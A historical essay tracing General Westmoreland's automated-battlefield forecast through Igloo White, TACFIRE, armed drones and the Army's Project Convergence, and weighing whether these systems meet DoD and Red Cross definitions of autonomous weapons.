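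In January 1972, the Oregon Daily Emerald imagined a future in which members of veterans' clubs listened to a stranger walk through the jungle and ordered the strike that killed him. It predicted that nobody would be able to tell who had died or "why the computer ordered the bombs dropped". The article also reported that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had put almost $30 million into the battlefield programme in 1970, and that the military was also funding artificial intelligence research on robots at Stanford Research Institute and MIT. The Stanford robot could pick out wooden blocks and knock them over, and the MIT robot could tell faces apart. The newspaper admitted that neither had been "drafted into battle" but argued that the Defense Department was not spending the money for nothing.

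This is an early link between the automated battlefield and artificial intelligence, but the evidence for it is thin. Both kinds of research had the same source of money, and the Emerald itself said that some of ARPA's projects had no official connection with the battlefield. The armed services were interested in artificial intelligence, and the Navy's research magazine published Marvin Minsky of MIT in 1972 (*How to Teach a Robot*) and Charles Rosen of Stanford Research Institute in 1973 (*The Future of Automation*). None of this shows that either laboratory was building part of Westmoreland's system. Robot research was still relevant to a weakness that the senators had heard about, because a machine that could recognise objects by sight might one day identify woodcutters, which a sensor that only detected vibrations in the ground could not.

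### Fort Hood and the ten-year deadline

The Army was trying to make the parts of the automated battlefield work together. Its test centre at Fort Hood, Project MASSTER (Mobile Army Sensor Systems Test, Evaluation and Review), had 282 staff in September 1970 and expected more than 500 in 1971. According to GAO, it tested equipment from the soldier's point of view. Some trials tested single devices, such as radars, thermal imagers and low-light television. In others, platoons and companies tried different mixtures of people and equipment, and battalions or larger forces tried new forms of organisation. Whatever succeeded would become part of the Integrated Battlefield Control System.

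Two computer systems were central to the plan. The truck-mounted TACFIRE would calculate aiming data for the artillery and help decide which guns should fire at which target. The Tactical Operations System, or TOS, would collect reports about friendly and enemy forces and pass them to commanders. With sensors supplying the reports, the two systems would cover most of the steps Westmoreland had described, from detection to fire. In March 1970 Brigadier General Wilson Reed wrote in a Pentagon bulletin for industry that he expected a first version of TOS in the mid-1970s.

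Proxmire had asked GAO how far all this would reduce the number of people in uniform. Officials said only that the sensors would need no additional personnel, because the services would draw the operators from their existing ranks. The Marine Corps, for example, was forming three sensor units of 40 people each. More than 2,000 Americans were already working on the sensor programme in Southeast Asia in October 1970. A sensor could relieve a soldier of guard duty, but somebody had to plant it, maintain it and listen to it, which helps explain why GAO saw no sign of an overall reduction in personnel. GAO was assessing the sensors of 1971, and a finished control system might have reduced the numbers more. The draft ended and Goldwater's volunteer army began in 1973, while the main computer systems were still in development.

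When Westmoreland's ten years ran out in October 1979, the Army had come closest to his forecast in automated fire direction. TACFIRE was in production and reaching its first artillery units around then. It could calculate and transmit firing data quickly, but it still relied heavily on human observers to find targets. TOS was several years behind Reed's forecast and still in development, as was REMBASS, the Army's replacement for its Vietnam-era ground sensors. Radars, night-vision devices and older sensors could watch a road or a base perimeter, but no Army system kept a whole combat area under constant surveillance. Nor had the Army joined its sensors, computers and guns into the single system Westmoreland had promised.

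## Whether the speech foresaw autonomous weapons

Writers have kept quoting the speech since its deadline passed, notably in work on drones and military technology. Such work can conflate three claims: that Westmoreland foresaw fast links between sensors and weapons, that he foresaw machines taking over the decision to kill, and that Igloo White was an early autonomous weapon. The evidence is good for the first claim and much weaker for the other two.

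### What later writers quoted

The geographer Derek Gregory has linked the speech to drone warfare. His 2011 openDemocracy essay, *The American way of bombing*, quoted Westmoreland's claim that "we can destroy anything we locate" and argued that the Vietnam War had produced the three technical elements of American drone strikes: unmanned aircraft, live visual surveillance, and a network linking sensors to weapons. *Lines of descent* (Gregory, 2012) quoted the same words and argued that drones had shortened the "kill-chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, so much that war seemed to have come "perilously close to Westmoreland's vision".

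Richard Wood opened *The Technical Revolution In Military Affairs* with a different extract. He quoted two consecutive sentences, the first about locating, tracking and targeting the enemy through data links, computers and automated fire control, and the second about needing fewer troops to hold the enemy in place. He set them beside the American Civil War general William Tecumseh Sherman's remark that war is cruelty and "you cannot refine it". Wood thought the two quotations illustrated the confusion that new technology was bringing to war.

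Neither Wood's extract nor Gregory's shorter essay includes the line about a system that "materially assists the tactical commander", or the lines about the troops Westmoreland still wanted to block the enemy. Wood and Gregory reasonably quote the most striking lines of the forecast, but nobody in those lines makes a decision, so a reader who knows only them could easily conclude that Westmoreland expected a battlefield without human judgement. The second sentence of Wood's extract makes that conclusion a little less likely, because it shows that Westmoreland was thinking about how many troops the Army would need.

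### Fast links from sensor to weapon

The armed drone is the best evidence that Westmoreland was right about sensors and weapons. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou writes in *How Drones Turned American Wars Into Manhunts and Humans Into Prey* that in the 1999 Kosovo war the Predator drone only filmed targets and marked them with a laser for F-16s to strike. In February 2001 a Predator fired a Hellfire missile in a test, and by the end of the year the United States was attacking people in Afghanistan with armed Predators. The same aircraft could now follow a target and fire a guided missile at it. That comes much closer to Westmoreland's two conditions, continuous tracking and a first shot that almost never misses, than Igloo White did.

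Delays remained when the sensor and the weapon were in different places. Gregory put the time between finding a fleeting target and attacking it at 30 to 45 minutes, and said the Air Force wanted to cut it to less than two minutes. A man walking at 4 kilometres an hour could get 2 to 3 kilometres away in 30 to 45 minutes, but only about 130 metres in two.

In autumn 2020 the US Army held a series of experiments called Project Convergence. The news site Breaking Defense reported that software found possible targets in satellite images and that the data reached artillery batteries in "tens of seconds" instead of the usual "tens of minutes". This closely matches the sequence in the speech, though it came 41 years after Westmoreland's deadline. *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (2026), from West Point's Modern War Journal, opened by claiming that artificial intelligence and autonomous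 systems "are not future concepts" and were already shortening the time for decisions in combat.

Westmoreland was describing equipment that the Army already had or was developing, so he needed less foresight than the later history might suggest. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, had made a bolder forecast in 1945, when he predicted that aircraft "with no men in them at all" might fight the next war. He also asked for research into remote-controlled planes with television cameras that could look through the leaves of trees for enemy equipment. His service had already tried to steer worn-out bombers full of explosives into German targets by television and radio. Gregory recounts that the test aircraft came down no closer than a mile and a half from the target, and that all fifteen missions failed.

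The armed drone also developed separately from the sensors in the speech. Chamayou traces it through the Lightning Bug, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that the Air Force flew in the Vietnam War. The United States scrapped its Lightning Bugs after the war and had almost stopped developing military drones by the late 1970s. Israel had acquired a few and kept working on them, and its successes helped to revive American interest in the 1980s. Gregory likewise treats drones and the sensor network as largely separate innovations that the military later combined. Westmoreland foresaw what this combination would do, but he did not foresee the armed drone.

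Chamayou writes that the main task in hunting people with drones is now to identify and locate the enemy rather than to immobilise him. Westmoreland expected much the same shift from immobilising the enemy to finding him, but he spoke only of locating him. Identification has remained difficult even with good cameras. According to Gregory, the CIA had authority from 2008 to kill people whose names it did not know if their "pattern of life", meaning their habits and movements, looked suspicious.

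American spotter pilots in Vietnam had used an informal version of this method. One remembered learning how many villagers normally worked in the rice fields around each village. Too many might mean visitors, and too few might mean the Viet Cong were recruiting or the villagers expected trouble and had stayed home. The pilot could see the people but had to guess what their movements meant.

### Who would decide to kill

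Westmoreland's summary left the decisions to the commander, and his remark about replacing "the man with the machine" was about manpower. The best argument that he nonetheless foresaw machines taking over human decisions is that when fire follows detection almost at once, a commander is tempted to let the machine decide.

Opponents of the war made the forecast much more clearly. In a 1972 study of the air war in Indochina, which Gregory quotes, researchers at Cornell University predicted that machines would eventually fight "target signatures", the patterns that targets leave on sensors, "with no human beings involved on either side". Senator Mike Gravel complained that American troops were withdrawing but leaving behind "an automated war", and he quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky's phrase "automated murder machine". In 1971 the journalists Paul Dickson and John Rothchild had imagined the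 whole world wired with sensors and weapons that would kill anyone who strayed from the straight line between home, office and shop.

The Cornell researchers also had a worry that did not depend on automatic weapons. They described an operator in an air-conditioned trailer, hundreds of miles from the battle, watching signals that looked no more like people than board-game counters. They thought such an operator would kill more easily, and that a government would be more willing to go to war if its own soldiers were safe.

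This worry is about people who still make the decisions, but from far away. It fits drone crews better than autonomous weapons, and Gregory thinks even the comparison with drones needs some care. Drone crews watch live video and may see the people they attack far more closely than a Second World War bomber crew could.

Drone operations still required many people. For Air Force operations in Afghanistan, Gregory lists pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators in Nevada, image analysts in Virginia, commanders and advisers in Qatar, and controllers with the troops on the ground. Westmoreland had hoped to save manpower, but in these operations much of it had moved elsewhere.

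### Two definitions and a column of trucks

Accounts of Igloo White differ on how much the machines did. The historian Paul Edwards wrote in a 1996 book, excerpted on the arts organisation Constant's web page *The Closed World*, that computers in Thailand calculated a convoy's direction and speed, and the coordinates went by radio to F-4s. The same computers could control the release of the bombs while the pilot did "no more than sit and watch". The passage describes no human decisions, so it is the best support for calling Igloo White an early autonomous weapon.

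*Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins*, an official American history page from the Vietnam War Commemoration, gives people a larger role, describing computers that sifted the data and analysts who assigned the air strikes. In Gregory's account, software filtered out signals caused by animals or heavy rain, and officers then chose which area to bomb and when.

The wartime sources support the accounts in which people took part. They also say the computer that released the bombs was in the F-4, whereas Edwards wrote that the computers in Thailand could release them. In either case, a computer that times the release over a place officers have chosen does the job of a bombsight.

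The filtering that Gregory mentions may have mattered more. Software could influence the officers' choice without making it, because they never consider a signal it hides and may start by assuming that a signal it displays means something is there.

Formal definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on who chooses the targets. The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when the machine finds and tracks them and times the shot.

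The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, says that autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". According to its 2021 position, a person activates the weapon, which later strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. That person therefore may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

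A column of supply trucks on a road makes a simple test. The Igloo White column below describes the Commando Bolt strikes.

| Step | The system in the speech | Igloo White | Project Convergence, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Ground sensors, radars and aircraft | Seismic and acoustic sensors | Software searching satellite images |
| Select | Computers assist, but the speech does not say who chooses | Two officers, using the computer's prediction of the convoy's route | Software proposes a target |
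| Approve | Not stated, though the system assists a commander | The same officers call for a strike | A person approves the order before it goes to the guns |
| Fire | Guns or aircraft, with automated fire control | An F-4 crew, with the aircraft's computer releasing the bombs | Artillery |

Igloo White does not meet either definition, because officers selected the trucks. Project Convergence does not meet them either, provided the person who approved the order chose the target rather than just accepting it. Nobody can classify Westmoreland's imagined system, because both definitions depend on who selects the target, and he left that vague.

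The small mines of the original 1966 barrier came closer to being autonomous weapons than the computers did. They arguably fit the Red Cross's description, since they explode on contact without any further human act, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. Any autonomy they had was of a very old kind that needed no computer.

Computer-controlled weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves appeared later, in air and missile defence. Breaking Defense gives the example of C-RAM, a gun system adapted from the Navy's Phalanx anti-missile gun to protect American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Such a system can fire on anything that meets criteria people have set in advance. Shooting down incoming shells does not require telling soldiers from woodcutters, but machines can also mistake friendly aircraft for enemy ones. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot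 missile batteries in automatic mode killed three American and British airmen this way in 2003.

### Thirty seconds at the mapboard

General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, explained the problem of speed at a conference on the law of future war. As a commander in Afghanistan, he had made life-and-death decisions around a map or a screen with his intelligence, operations and fire support officers. A lawyer was always there and always had a say. In a fast, automated war, Murray said, commanders would not "have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard". He had no solution, and according to Breaking Defense neither did the speakers who followed him.

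Critics of such systems argue that keeping a person in the process may then give that person very little control. The machine picks a target and recommends an attack. The operator has a few seconds, sees only what the machine displays, and knows from experience that it is usually right. He may start to approve everything, a habit known as automation bias. Murray himself imagined a swarm of a hundred drones. If they all arrived within a minute and one person had to approve each shot, that person would have 0.6 seconds for each, and in practice the machine would be selecting the targets.

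Murray answered that he would let a weapon fire by itself at drones or missiles, but wanted a person involved in any decision to have "a lethal effect against another human." He said that at Project Convergence, somebody approved every order before it reached the guns. In his view, the algorithm only makes a recommendation, and the soldier behind the gun can refuse to fire. The military argument is that responsibility therefore stays with the soldier and his commanders, as it did before computers.

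Murray also argued that software could reduce mistakes. During the Cold War, the Army considered a tank gunner ready for battle if he could tell friendly from enemy vehicles on flash cards 80 per cent of the time. Murray said experimental software had reached about 98.8 per cent.

This comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. Eighty per cent was a pass mark, so many gunners presumably did better. The software could also make more mistakes in total if it looked at far more vehicles. In a thousand identifications, a gunner at the pass mark makes 200 mistakes and the software makes 12, but software that handles twenty times as many vehicles makes 240. A person could catch some of these mistakes, given enough time and a reason to doubt the machine. Recognising a tank is also easier than working out whether a man on a trail is a soldier, and the figure of 98.8 per cent doesn't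 measure how well software does the harder task.

A commander who lacks time to decide during an attack can still limit the area, the period and the kind of target beforehand. This works fairly well for a gun that shoots only at incoming shells. It worked badly in South Vietnam's "free bomb zones", where, according to the openDemocracy essay, B-52s bombed whole boxes on the map without precise coordinates or detailed intelligence. People had made that decision in advance too, but this did not protect farmers inside the boxes.

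The Pentagon's directive is looser than Murray's rule about human targets, which Breaking Defense described as official policy. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack people. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in late 2026. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a text. Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Murray set nearly the same limit, but a later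 commander could change it.
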